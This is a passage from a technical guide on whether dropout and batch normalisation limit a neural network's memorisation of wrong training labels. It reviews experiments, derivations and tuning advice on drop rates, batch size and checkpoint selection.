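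The approximation understates the penalty on very confident predictions, but a direct argument leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a feature occurs in only one training example, which is mislabelled. Its weight receives no gradient when dropout switches the feature off, and when the feature is on, a larger weight always lowers the cross-entropy, because this loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the recorded label. The weight therefore keeps growing, and the classifier eventually reproduces the false label with dropout turned off. Dropout slows memorisation in this case but does not limit it. The squared loss stopped at 50% only because a scaled-up output could overshoot its target.

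### What changes in a deep network

A deep network learns its own features, so it can respond to dropout by storing the same information in more units. The linear formula is therefore a rough guide at best, but a modified form of it still applies. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) shows that dropout in a deep network approximately adds a penalty on how sensitive the output is to changes in the hidden units at each training example. As in logistic regression, the penalty is heaviest for classes with intermediate predicted probabilities.

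They call this the explicit effect because it changes the average loss. Dropout also has an implicit effect. It makes the gradient noisier, because each step uses one random set of switched-off units. To separate the two effects, they averaged the gradient over k random draws of the switched-off units, which reduces the noise without changing the average loss.

The main tests used recurrent language models on Penn Treebank, which has about 890,000 words and punctuation marks. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better. Without dropout, the best validation perplexity was around 120. Dropout lowered it to 73.8, the explicit penalty alone to 84.5, and the penalty with artificial gradient noise to 73.0. Tuned weight decay lowered it only to 112.0. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million words, the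 noise made little difference. A transformer reached 23.4 with ordinary dropout and 23.1 when the noise was reduced by averaging the gradient over four draws, compared with 29.5 without any regularisation.

None of this data had wrong labels added, so the experiment shows how dropout regularises but is only indirect evidence of how it handles wrong labels. On small datasets, part of dropout's benefit comes from gradient noise. Larger batches average some of that noise away, so a keep probability tuned with batches of 64 may be too high or too low with batches of 1,024.

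*Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) finds that under dropout, the incoming weights of hidden units tend to line up along a few shared directions, which makes the network effectively simpler. It also finds that training ends in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. A simpler network is less able to memorise many unrelated label errors, but it can still learn an error that is consistent across examples.

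*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) makes the most literal claim of robustness. It sets up a game where a statistician picks a generalised linear model and an adversary corrupts the inputs by multiplying each feature by its own random factor, within set limits. The adversary does the most damage by deleting features at random, as dropout does, so the statistician's best response is to train with dropout. The model's average loss on data corrupted in this way is no higher than its training loss with dropout on.

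The guarantee applies to sensors that fail independently and survey answers with random gaps. The adversary in the game can't change labels or add the same sticker to fifty images, so dropout is optimal only against inputs that go missing at random.

### Tests on random labels

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, ran the comparison that people most often cite for dropout as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with its real labels, and trained the same design separately on CIFAR-10 with every label random. They repeated this for each of six regularisers at a range of strengths:

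- dropout on hidden units, at drop rates from 0 to 0.9
- dropout on the inputs, over the same range
- Gaussian noise added to the inputs
- Gaussian noise added to the hidden units
- weight decay
- dropout combined with adversarial training

For each setting, they compared how well the network fitted the random labels with how well it classified validation images after training on the real ones. A good defence reduces the fit to random labels without changing validation accuracy. Dropout came closest to this, and did better still when combined with adversarial training. The result shows that the right strength makes a difference, at least in this network, which partly answers what Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had left open when they tested regularisers at fixed strengths.

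No network in this comparison was trained on a mixture of right and wrong labels. The experiment shows that some dropout rates hinder memorisation when there is nothing else to learn, and that the same rates do little harm when the labels are correct. Both effects would probably appear together on a dataset with 20% errors, but that is an extrapolation. Arpit and colleagues also say that dropout limits how fast networks memorise, which fits the argument about cross-entropy above, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened in a longer run.

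A second test from the same year, in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), had a different result. The paper trained a fully connected network on MNIST and larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with random labels and with dropout at 0.5 on every fully connected layer. It reports that these networks still fitted the random labels. The convolutional layers had no dropout, which may partly explain this, since they could learn to identify individual images without interference. The paper's own method, which learns how much noise to give each weight, resisted random labels when training started from scratch, but fitted them when training started from a network that had already memorised them.

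### Tests on a mixture of right and wrong labels

Becker and colleagues ran the more direct test in the experiments behind their random-label heads. They trained a small image transformer on ImageNet with 10% false labels and varied dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network to give the recorded label slightly less than full probability. Each reduced the share of false labels that the network fitted, and strong weight decay brought it close to zero.

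So dropout works on a real mixture too, but it isn't the only regulariser that does. Dropout was the best single regulariser in Arpit's convolutional networks, while weight decay could be almost fully effective in this transformer. The two experiments differ in architecture, dataset and noise, so they don't establish a general ranking. Someone who tests only dropout may well miss a setting of a simpler regulariser that works better.

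In *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, Goel and Chen (2021) tested Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that stays on when the network is in use. It runs each input through the network several times with different units off and averages the outputs, making it a kind of prediction ensemble whose members share their weights. They trained networks with dropout on every layer, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Animal-10N (a set of animal photographs with real annotation errors) with 35% uniform label noise.

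On all three datasets, the network with Monte Carlo dropout ended with higher accuracy on clean test images than the plain network. On MNIST, the two had similar training accuracy after 100 epochs but very different test accuracy. This is some evidence that dropout does more than slow training, although training accuracy on a mix of correct and wrong labels doesn't show which ones a network has fitted. Dropout also left many more units almost inactive. In the first fully connected layer of the MNIST network, 51% of units barely responded to any test image, compared with 9% in the plain network. Goel and Chen think this sparser network has less capacity to memorise noise, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing sparsity alone.

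They also didn't compare Monte Carlo dropout with ordinary dropout, so the gain could come from switching units off in training or from averaging several predictions afterwards. Only the averaging adds computation every time the model runs. Their test of where to put dropout is more useful for choosing a setting. On MNIST, dropout on all layers gave the best test accuracy, and dropout on only some layers, such as the convolutional or the final ones, still beat using no dropout.

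Ordinary dropout treats the units of a layer alike. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, instead used nested dropout, which puts the units in a fixed order, picks a random cut-off and switches off every unit after it. The first units are on most often, so the network has to store the most widely useful information in them. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that nested dropout helps against label noise and combines well with co-teaching, in which two networks select probably clean examples for each other.

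### Dropout on a model of the noise

Dropout can also regularise an explicit model of the labelling errors. To model these errors, Jindal, Nokleby and Chen (2017), in *Learning Deep Networks from Noisy Labels with Dropout Regularization*, add a layer to an ordinary classifier. The layer converts the classifier's probabilities for each class into probabilities for the recorded labels. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 100% for an image, the extra layer might output 73% for "cat" and 3% for each of nine other classes. Training compares the extra layer's output with the recorded labels. After training, they remove the extra layer and use the classifier alone.

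The classifier can memorise the wrong labels itself, which makes the extra layer redundant. To prevent this, Jindal and colleagues apply dropout to the class probabilities before they enter the extra layer, with a keep probability of only 0.1. Dropout switches off the same classes for every example in a batch. With ten classes, all ten are off in about 35% of batches, and the classifier learns nothing from those batches. In the other batches, the extra layer receives only some of the class probabilities, so it can't learn simply to copy them. It ends up overestimating how unreliable the labels are.

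For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the replacement labels came from all ten classes, so "30% noise" means 27% of the labels were wrong. The test error was as follows.

| Noise level | Ordinary classifier | With noise layer, no dropout | With noise layer and dropout | With the true noise rates supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.8% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 33.4% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
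| 70% | 48.3% | 37.1% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

The same network trained on clean labels had an error of 20.5%. The noise layer accounts for 70% to 88% of the improvement, and dropout adds 0.8 to 4.1 points. On MNIST, the full method cut the error at the 70% noise level from 44.4% to 3.1%, but Jindal and colleagues give no MNIST figure for the noise layer without dropout.

The method is weaker when some confusions are more common than others. With uneven noise at 30%, it cut the error from 30.5% to 25.4%, but at 70% only from 65.6% to 63.0%. The layers trained with dropout learned a nearly uniform pattern of label errors even when the real pattern was uneven. If annotators confuse trucks with automobiles and hardly anything else, a noise layer fitted to a few hundred double-checked labels would be a better starting point. The whole approach also assumes that a label error depends only on the true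 class, so it cannot represent a tendency to mislabel blurry trucks in particular.

### Giving memorisation its own units

Ordinary dropout drops a different random set of units each time the network sees an example, so a network that memorises the example has to spread the information across many units. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that a network often depends on only about five units to reproduce a memorised label. They then designed example-tied dropout, which instead aims to direct the memorised information to units chosen in advance.

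One form of dropout splits the units of a layer into a shared pool and a reserve. The shared units are on for every example. Each training example is also assigned a small, fixed set of reserve units, which are on for that example and mostly off for others. The shared units can learn patterns common to many examples, because all of those examples train them. An example's reserve units can learn its oddities with little interference from other examples. After training, the whole reserve is switched off permanently.

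Removing the reserve cut accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3%. With ten classes, chance alone could produce about that many matches, so little sign of memorisation remained. The gap between training and test accuracy also shrank. Accuracy fell on some correctly labelled images too, mostly ambiguous or unusual ones, because removal affects a correctly labelled cat of a kind that appears only once in the same way as a mislabelled cat.

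Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, apply the idea to language models, which can reproduce text word for word after seeing it repeatedly in training. They show that such text is hard to remove after ordinary training if it reads like natural language, because the model stores it in the same units that support its general ability. In their method, each sequence has an identifier that switches on the same set of memorisation units every time the sequence is repeated. Each repetition strengthens those units, and other text can't overwrite what they store because it doesn't use them. They trained models with over a billion parameters this way and could remove the memorised sequences while keeping general language ability.

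Both methods attach the reserve to single examples or sequences, which limits their defence against consistent corruption. If fifty stop signs carry the same sticker and the same false label, each has its own reserve units, but all fifty also train the shared pool, which can then learn to associate the sticker with the false label. The same can happen with a false claim that appears in a thousand differently worded documents. A trainer could give all the examples from a suspect source one common reserve and remove it, but this requires knowing which source to suspect. It also risks removing useful information found only in that source.

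### Language models that read their data once

Dropout is classically used with small datasets and many epochs. Large language models usually read most of their training text only once, which gives them fewer chances to memorise scattered errors. Practice has changed accordingly. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a drop rate of 0.1 (q = 0.9), while no dropout is reported for more recent models such as LLaMA.

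Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether to leave dropout out of single-epoch pretraining. They trained BERT-base, which fills in missing words, on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They also trained two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and with "early dropout", which is on for the first 35% of training and then off.

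The models without dropout did best on every measure of ability. They had a lower loss on unseen text, the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the BERT model answered questions better after fine-tuning and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher drop rates reduced performance more, and early dropout was also worse than none. These results show how much ability is lost to dropout, but they don't measure its protection against bad data, because the training text had no added errors. In a single pass over the data, dropout probably has little memorisation to prevent, except of text that occurs many times.

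Dropout also made the finished BERT models harder to correct with one of the two methods the researchers used to change individual facts. The method that adjusts the weights succeeded significantly more often on the model trained without dropout, while the other worked equally well on both. The researchers explain the difference by saying that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact. A false fact stored in several places is harder to remove, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find and fix bad training data later.

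Dropout helps more when a model reads the same text repeatedly. Wei, Kakade and Ma trained models on Penn Treebank, going over fewer than a million tokens many times, and dropout cut perplexity by more than a third. Fine-tuning is more like this case than like pretraining, since the dataset is small and training often lasts several epochs. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on during fine-tuning for this reason, at a rate of 0.15 in the sentence-judging task, but didn't compare it with fine-tuning without dropout. If a fine-tuning set is suspect, it is best to test fine-tuning both with and without dropout. If the suspect data was in the pretraining text, the model has already trained on it, and dropout during fine-tuning is too late to prevent that.

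### Choosing the rate

For a single pass over a very large dataset, q = 1 (no dropout) is the sensible default. For repeated passes, a short sweep over hidden-layer values such as 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 covers most of the useful range. Srivastava and colleagues recommended 0.5 to 0.8 for hidden units and about 0.8 for inputs such as image pixels, but they were addressing ordinary overfitting, not wrong labels. The c/√n rule from Blanchet and colleagues is a rough guide to how the drop rate should change with the number of examples n. If a drop rate of 0.2 suits 500 examples, the rule gives 0.02 for 50,000. The rule comes from generalised linear models and doesn't account for label noise, so it supports including mild settings in the sweep but doesn't replace the sweep.

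The network may also need to be wider. At q = 0.5 only half the units are on at any step, so a layer that was just large enough becomes too small. Srivastava and colleagues suggest dividing the original number of units by q, which here doubles the layer. The extra width may matter more when labels are noisy. Arpit and colleagues found that on MNIST the best network for noisy data was larger than the best one for clean data, possibly because extra units let a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data. They did not find this relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

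Each value of q needs its own learning rate and enough epochs to converge. The comparison should include the best checkpoint from the run without dropout, which may beat the final weights of a run with dropout. It should also include weight decay, which did well in the ImageNet test.

If the errors are random and the trainer roughly knows their rate ρ, training accuracy measured with dropout off gives a quick check for memorisation. A network that has memorised nothing can match at most about 1 − ρ of the recorded labels. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and the network matches 85% of all labels. Correct labels can account for at most 60 of those 85 percentage points, so at least 25 come from false labels, which means the network has fitted at least 62.5% of the false labels. The check fails for human errors, because a network can match those by learning the annotators' habits.

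Too much dropout often shows first in rare classes. Becker and colleagues used the penalty on their random-label heads to suppress memorisation on a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, and the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Average accuracy can hide such a loss, so the smallest classes are worth checking separately. The table lists the most common signs, all measured with dropout off.

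| Sign | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising | Too little dropout, or too long a run | Keep the checkpoint at the peak, then test a lower q |
| The network fits false labels almost as often as correct ones | Too little regularisation | Lower q, or increase weight decay |
| The fit to correct labels is poor but still improving at the end | Too short a run for this q | Train longer before changing q |
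| The fit to correct labels is poor and has stopped improving | Too much dropout, or too small a network | Raise q, or widen the layers |
| Memorisation falls, but random predictions rise more than recovery | Too much dropout | Raise q |
| The smallest classes lose accuracy while the others hold steady | The network no longer learns rare cases | Raise q, or collect more examples of those classes |
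| The network repeats false labels on corrupted examples that it never saw | The errors form a pattern | Check and correct labels |

Lowering q is unlikely to help with the pattern in the last row and may do harm, because the true pattern can have less redundant support than the false one. If the network also uses batch normalisation (BN), dropout changes the activations whose averages BN stores, so a value of q that worked without BN needs to be tested again.

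## Deciding whether to use batch normalisation

Many engineers rely on batch normalisation (BN) as a mild regulariser, because it makes an image's activations vary slightly with the other examples in the batch. Experiments with wrong labels have had mixed results. On images, networks with BN memorised more wrong labels than networks without it, but on a small arithmetic task BN suppressed memorisation.

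### Noise from the rest of the batch

A batch of B examples gives only an estimate of an activation's true mean. If the activation has a standard deviation of σ, the estimate is typically off by σ/√B, which is 0.18σ for a batch of 32 and 0.03σ for a batch of 1,024. The batch's standard deviation is also an estimate, and its error for a bell-shaped distribution is about 0.13σ at 32 and 0.02σ at 1,024, by the formula in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

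Luo and colleagues show that, in a one-layer network, this noise has roughly the same effect as normalising with the mean and spread of the whole training set and adding a penalty on γ², where γ is BN's learned scale. The strength of this penalty, which they call gamma decay, is inversely proportional to batch size, so it is 32 times weaker at a batch size of 1,024 than at 32.

In another experiment, a linear model learned from a "teacher" whose outputs carried random noise with a variance of 0.25. When there were about as many examples as weights, plain SGD overfitted the noise badly. BN with batches of 32 did much better, and its error matched the prediction for a gamma decay of 1/(2B), or about 0.016, where B is the batch size. A decay of 0.25, sixteen times as strong, did better still. BN's noise therefore gave some protection against random errors in the training targets, but much less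 than a tuned penalty would have.

The effect also appeared in a deep network with correct labels. When Luo and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024 for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy fell and the gap between training and validation loss widened. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each block of layers recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made networks more robust to label noise, because the gradients from randomly labelled examples partly cancel within a batch. But a larger batch also weakens BN's regularisation, so only a test on the data in question can show whether a larger or smaller batch is safer.

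Noise may also account for only a small part of BN's effect. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) attribute its better generalisation mainly to the larger learning rates it allows. A comparison at one small learning rate could miss most of that benefit.

### How corrupted inputs affect clean ones

Suppose 31 clean examples in a batch of 32 have activations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one damaged photograph has an activation of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.31 and the standard deviation to 2.0. Batch normalisation shifts the clean activations down and halves the differences between them.

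A larger batch dilutes the effect of a single damaged image, but it does not reduce the distortion when damage occurs throughout the dataset. If one image in 32 is damaged, a batch of 1,024 contains about 32 damaged images, and its mean and standard deviation are still about 0.31 and 2.0, although they vary less from batch to batch.

In *Instance Enhancement Batch Normalization*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from mixing very different images in one batch. They trained a 164-layer network on batches of 100 CIFAR-100 photographs plus 240 or 360 images of clothes or handwritten digits. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.3% to between 71.3% and 73.1%. The loss is small given that more than two-thirds of each batch came from another dataset, and some of it may be due to the network having to learn two datasets at once.

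Networks with batch normalisation (BN) don't always recover from a steady distortion of their normalised activations, even though BN should easily undo it by learning a new scale and shift. When Liang and colleagues multiplied the normalised activations in every BN layer by 0.8 and added 0.8, average accuracy fell to 45.4%. The standard deviation between runs was 31 points, so the distortion evidently ruined some runs but not others.

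Extreme activations also occur in undamaged data. Horváth and Al-afandi (2020), in *Filtered Batch Normalization*, found that 51 of 50,000 validation images produced activations more than 14 standard deviations from the mean in one channel near the end of a trained ImageNet network. All 51 showed people with masks. With batches of 16, about one batch in 61 would contain such an image. Their remedy calculates the mean and standard deviation, leaves out values more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, and recalculates both from the rest. It improved accuracy and speed on ordinary datasets, but they didn't try it on corrupted ones.

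The threshold needs care in small batches, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. The damaged photograph above is only 4.8 standard deviations from the batch mean. In a fully connected layer, no example in a batch of 32 can be more than √31 (about 5.6) standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 7, one of the values Horváth and Al-afandi suggest, would never remove anything. The limit is higher in convolutional layers, because they also pool their statistics over image positions.

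The averages that BN stores for inference are another weak point. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) shows that the usual moving average of batch statistics can be inaccurate and make validation results unstable. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) finds that re-estimating the statistics from a few representative inputs, without retraining, partly corrects a network's errors on corrupted images. If damaged training images have distorted the stored averages, recomputing them on a few thousand checked images should fix the averages, but it won't undo the effect of the damaged images on the network's weights.

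### A preference for features that rarely vary

BN can also change which features a network relies on. *Counterbalancing Teacher* (Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear regression with more weights than examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent converges to the setting with the smallest Σθⱼ², where θⱼ is the weight on feature j. If the features are normalised first, it converges to the one with the smallest Σsⱼ²θⱼ², where sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. Large weights on features that vary little then add almost nothing to the sum being minimised.

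Suppose the data require only that two weights add up to 1, and the features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. Each weight is 0.5 without normalisation, but with it the feature that varies less gets 0.96 and the other gets 0.04.

Rare features vary little too. A sticker on 50 of 50,000 images, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of about 0.001, while a feature on half the images has a variance of 0.25. With normalisation, a weight on the sticker is penalised 250 times less than the same weight on the common feature. Dropout in linear regression removes the disadvantage of rare features in much the same way.

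Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conjecture that the same preference arises in each layer of a deep network. In one test, they trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 3s after adding a red and a blue square to every 3. The network with BN relied mainly on the squares, while the same design without BN also used other parts of the image and stayed accurate when the squares were missing. BN may therefore be risky when training data contain consistent errors, such as a scanner smear that predicts the label. Across several architectures, removing BN reduced errors on corrupted or unfamiliar test images but increased errors on ordinary ones.

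### More memorised labels on images

Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) report the most direct test of batch normalisation (BN) with wrong labels in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*. They trained five image networks (LeNet, DenseNet and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers), each with and without BN, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced between 5% and 30% of the training labels with false ones drawn at random from the other classes. Each run lasted 200 epochs and used the Adam optimiser at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 256, and no dropout or data augmentation. They repeated each experiment five times.

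The networks with BN fitted more of the false labels on every dataset and at every noise level. For the 50-layer ResNet on MNIST, the difference ranged from 3 to 29 points. The gap usually widened as the share of false labels grew. In a separate test, Doan and colleagues took images from another dataset, gave them one of CIFAR-10's labels and added them to that dataset. Networks with BN fitted these images perfectly, and those without it fitted about 3% fewer.

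BN sped up learning on the correct labels as well as the false ones, so speed could explain some of the difference. To check, Doan and colleagues compared checkpoints after the same number of training steps, at the same test loss and at the same level of general performance. The networks with BN still tended to have memorised more. This is good evidence that speed isn't the whole explanation, though matching checkpoints by their fit to the correctly labelled training examples would have tested selectivity more cleanly. They also don't report recovery scores, so the networks without BN may have replaced some of the false labels with random predictions.

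Doan and colleagues estimated leave-one-out influence by training networks on different subsets of data with 10% false labels. Nearly all the mislabelled images had a large influence on their own predictions when the networks used batch normalisation, but this influence varied widely without it.

They also ran membership inference attacks, which predict whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Their attack used 32 reference models to learn how predictions differ between examples seen and unseen in training. It scored about 5 points higher against networks with BN when some CIFAR-10 labels were false, and at least 1 point higher even on the original data. The gap remained between networks with similar clean accuracy. This is a drawback of using BN on medical records and other private data, even when every label is right.

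The networks without BN still memorised less in 18 of 20 comparisons when the learning rate was ten times as high, which matters because BN's advantage may depend on larger rates. The result also held for other optimisers and batch sizes, and on two further datasets, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. However, Doan and colleagues did not tune the rate separately for each network, so the experiment doesn't show how the best version with BN compares with the best version without it.

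### Why an outlier might be learned faster

Doan and colleagues explain the result with a model of a single channel and two classes. An input x produces an activation h = w·x + b. Without BN, the output is z = a·h + c. With BN, it is

z = a(γ(h − μ)/σ + β) + c,

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the batch. The recorded label y is +1 or −1, and the margin y·z measures how firmly the model gives that label. The argument follows one outlier, an example whose activation is far from the batch mean, after the model has already fitted the rest of the batch.

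1. Without BN, a small change in h changes the output by a times as much. With BN, ignoring for now any change in μ and σ, the factor is aγ/σ.
2. This factor acts twice in a training step. It scales the gradient that changes w, and then it scales the effect of the new w on the output. Without BN, one step increases the outlier's margin by η·p·a²·‖x‖², where η is the learning rate, p is the probability that the model still gives the other class and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. With BN, a² becomes (aγ/σ)².
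3. The outlier also moves μ and σ, and this cancels part of the step. If it is t standard deviations from the mean, the fraction left is κ = 1 − (1 + t²)/B. The reduction also acts twice, so it contributes κ².
4. Dividing the growth with BN by the growth without it gives (γ/σ)²κ². For B = 256 and t = 5, κ² is 0.81. If γ/σ is 2, BN makes the outlier's margin grow 3.2 times as fast.
5. The ratio γ/σ tends to rise during training. An outlier that the model has not fitted pushes γ up in proportion to t, while examples that it has fitted hardly affect γ. The typical examples largely determine σ, since an outlier at t = 5 contributes only about 10% of the variance in a batch of 256. A larger γ then speeds up the fitting of the outlier, although the growth becomes very slow once the outlier's margin is large.

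The κ² in step 3 is an approximation that assumes the outlier's input has little in common with the others and that the other inputs contribute little to the change.

The formula also implies that BN can slow memorisation in small batches. For B = 32 and t = 5, κ is 0.19, so γ/σ would have to exceed 5.3 for BN to speed it up. Doan and colleagues found more memorisation with BN at each batch size they tried on the 18-layer ResNet. This may still be consistent with the formula, because a convolutional layer averages over many positions in each image and so uses far more than B values.

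A weakness of the explanation is that it defines outliers by their activations, not their labels. A mislabelled image of a typical cat may not be an outlier in any channel, while a correctly labelled image of a rare breed may be one in several. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect BN to speed up the learning of unusual examples, whether or not their labels are correct.

The size of γ/σ is also partly arbitrary. Doubling w and b doubles σ and halves the ratio without changing the network's output. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they rely on comparisons from the same starting point and on how the ratio changes with the share of false labels, rather than on whether it is above 1.

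### Penalising the ratio, or changing the normaliser

Their remedy, BNReg, adds the ratio to the training loss:

λ · (classification loss) + (1 − λ) · Σ log((γ/σ)²),

where the sum runs over the BN layers and λ sets the balance. In their tests it cut the share of false labels fitted from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the uncorrupted examples stayed close to 100%. It beat dropout, noise added to the inputs and early-learning regularisation, a method designed for noisy labels. On LeNet, it also reduced membership leakage more than removing BN did.

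These results are striking, but they don't establish that the ratio causes memorisation. A network can lower the penalty by making w larger, which leaves its outputs unchanged. According to Luo and colleagues' analysis, larger weights before a BN layer also reduce the effective learning rate. BNReg may therefore work partly by slowing training, so the right comparison is an early checkpoint from an ordinary run. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, the penalty keeps pushing the ratio down. Doan and colleagues found that giving the penalty more weight reduced memorisation further but worsened generalisation.

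Switching from batch normalisation to group, instance or layer normalisation did not solve the problem. In ResNets on CIFAR-10, all three led to more memorisation than no normalisation, and layer normalisation had the same effect in an image transformer. This counts against the explanation based on batches, because none of the three uses statistics from other examples. Something they share with batch normalisation, such as easier optimisation, may account for much of the effect.

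### Less memorisation in modular arithmetic

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, came to the opposite conclusion using a task with an exact rule. Their networks learned to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The researchers trained on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, with random answers for a fraction of the training set, and tested on the rest. The main network had one hidden layer of 500 units, each of which squared its input, and was trained on squared error.

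In this task, each unit's weights show what it is doing. A network that has learned the rule has weights that rise and fall in regular waves as the input number increases, while units that memorise single answers have irregular weights. Doshi and colleagues scored each unit's regularity by splitting its weights into frequencies with amplitudes uₖ and calculating Σ|uₖ|⁴ / (Σ|uₖ|²)². The score is 1 for a single frequency and 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong.

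Without regularisation, a network trained on half the sums, with 35% of the answers corrupted, reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training answers and the test sums. It had memorised the errors and also learned the rule. Removing its least regular units erased the memorised errors but left it able to solve the test sums, whereas it lost the rule and kept the wrong answers when the most regular units were removed.

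With enough weight decay, test accuracy stayed at 100% while training accuracy settled near 65%, because the network now gave the true answers to the corrupted sums. Dropout could do the same, and both methods turned irregular units into regular ones. Doshi and colleagues attribute dropout's effect to redundancy, since several units can carry the same frequency and the network can still apply the rule when some of them are off. Very strong weight decay eventually destroyed what the network had learned, and very strong dropout kept it from learning the task.

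In a network trained on 65% of the sums with 20% corruption, irregular units were about as common with BN as without it. But the network with BN learned small values of γ for these units and larger values for the regular ones, which weakened the memorised answers without removing them.

Part of the benefit came from training in small batches. Doshi and colleagues trained models with BN, with layer normalisation and with no normalisation, using 30% corruption and batches of 64. All three memorised the errors when trained on 40% of the sums, memorised some of them at 50%, and ignored them at 80%. Across a wider range of settings, normalisation, especially BN, did make models more likely to ignore errors. Layer normalisation helped too, but without turning down the irregular units.

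### What could reconcile the results

| | Doan and colleagues | Doshi and colleagues, main BN run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying images | Addition modulo 97 |
| Network | Five convolutional designs | One hidden layer, squared activation |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Length | 200 epochs | About 8,000 steps, or 84 epochs |
| Weight decay | None listed | None listed |
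| Effect of BN | More false labels fitted | Memorising units turned down |

Architecture has the best evidence behind it, because Doshi and colleagues varied it. When they used a three-layer network with a standard activation function, BN no longer stopped the network from memorising the wrong answers, although the network still learned the rule. In the smaller network, BN sits directly before the output layer, so each γ controls one unit's entire contribution to the answer. A deeper network can send memorised information through many paths, so turning down one unit has less effect. Image networks are much more like the deeper network.

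The task probably matters too. In modular addition, a network can compute every sum from a few dozen wave patterns, so once it has learned the rule, it can easily do without the units that memorise. Image classification has no such rule, and the features that identify a mislabelled photograph may also help classify other photographs.

The loss function is another plausible reason for the disagreement, since cross-entropy, unlike squared error, keeps falling as the margin on a memorised label grows. Doshi and colleagues found that networks without BN needed much more regularisation to ignore wrong answers when trained on cross-entropy than on squared error. They didn't report results for BN with cross-entropy, so the loss function's part in the disagreement is untested.

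The stopping point could matter because regularised networks in the arithmetic task first memorised the errors and later unlearned them. Stopping a run between those two stages would make the regulariser look useless. But long training doesn't always bring unlearning. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 for 200,000 epochs with cross-entropy, light weight decay and no BN, and the large networks still fitted the wrong answers. With stronger weight decay, only larger networks could fit them. Nothing in the image results suggests that unlearning would have begun soon after 200 epochs.

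Liu and Lu also found that their networks fitted wrong answers slightly before correct ones at the start of training, both in arithmetic and on MNIST. They used the whole training set in every step, and the usual order of early learning may not hold in that case. So networks can learn wrong labels quickly without BN, and a comparison from the first few epochs can depend heavily on the batch size.

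Weight decay is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since neither study lists any for its main BN runs. It could still change the result in practice, because most people who train networks use it. The missing experiment would train the same image networks with and without BN, tune weight decay and the learning rate separately for each, and report both memorisation and recovery scores.

### Choosing and monitoring

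There is no good case for adding BN to an image classifier as a defence against suspect labels, but it may still be worth using for other reasons. Many standard architectures depend on it for fast, stable training, and Doan and colleagues found that removing it lowered test accuracy, though by less than it lowered memorisation. A sensible default is to keep BN where the architecture was designed for it and rely on checkpoint selection, dropout or weight decay to limit memorisation. Because BN speeds up the fitting of both right and wrong labels, the best checkpoint may come early, so it is worth saving weights more than once per epoch at the start.

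A version without batch normalisation is worth training when the data contain private records, when unusual examples are likely to be errors, or when a consistent artefact may predict the label. It needs its own learning rate, usually a lower one. The trainer can then compare how many known false labels each version fits, using checkpoints where both fit the same share of correct labels.

Shrinking the weights before a BN layer doesn't change the network's outputs, because BN cancels the change in scale. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weight decay on these weights has no direct regularising effect. Weight decay can still regularise the network through γ and the layers without normalisation. Some training scripts exempt γ, which removes one of the few places where weight decay could limit memorisation, so the comparison should include runs with and without this exemption.

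During training, γ/σ is useful only for comparing runs. If it rises much faster than it does when the same network trains on cleaner data, the network may be fitting outliers. Checking how well the network fits the labels known to be false can confirm this. It also helps to evaluate a checkpoint twice on the same validation images, once with stored statistics and once with fresh batch statistics. A large difference in the results suggests that the stored averages are bad, and recomputing them in another pass over checked data can fix this without retraining.

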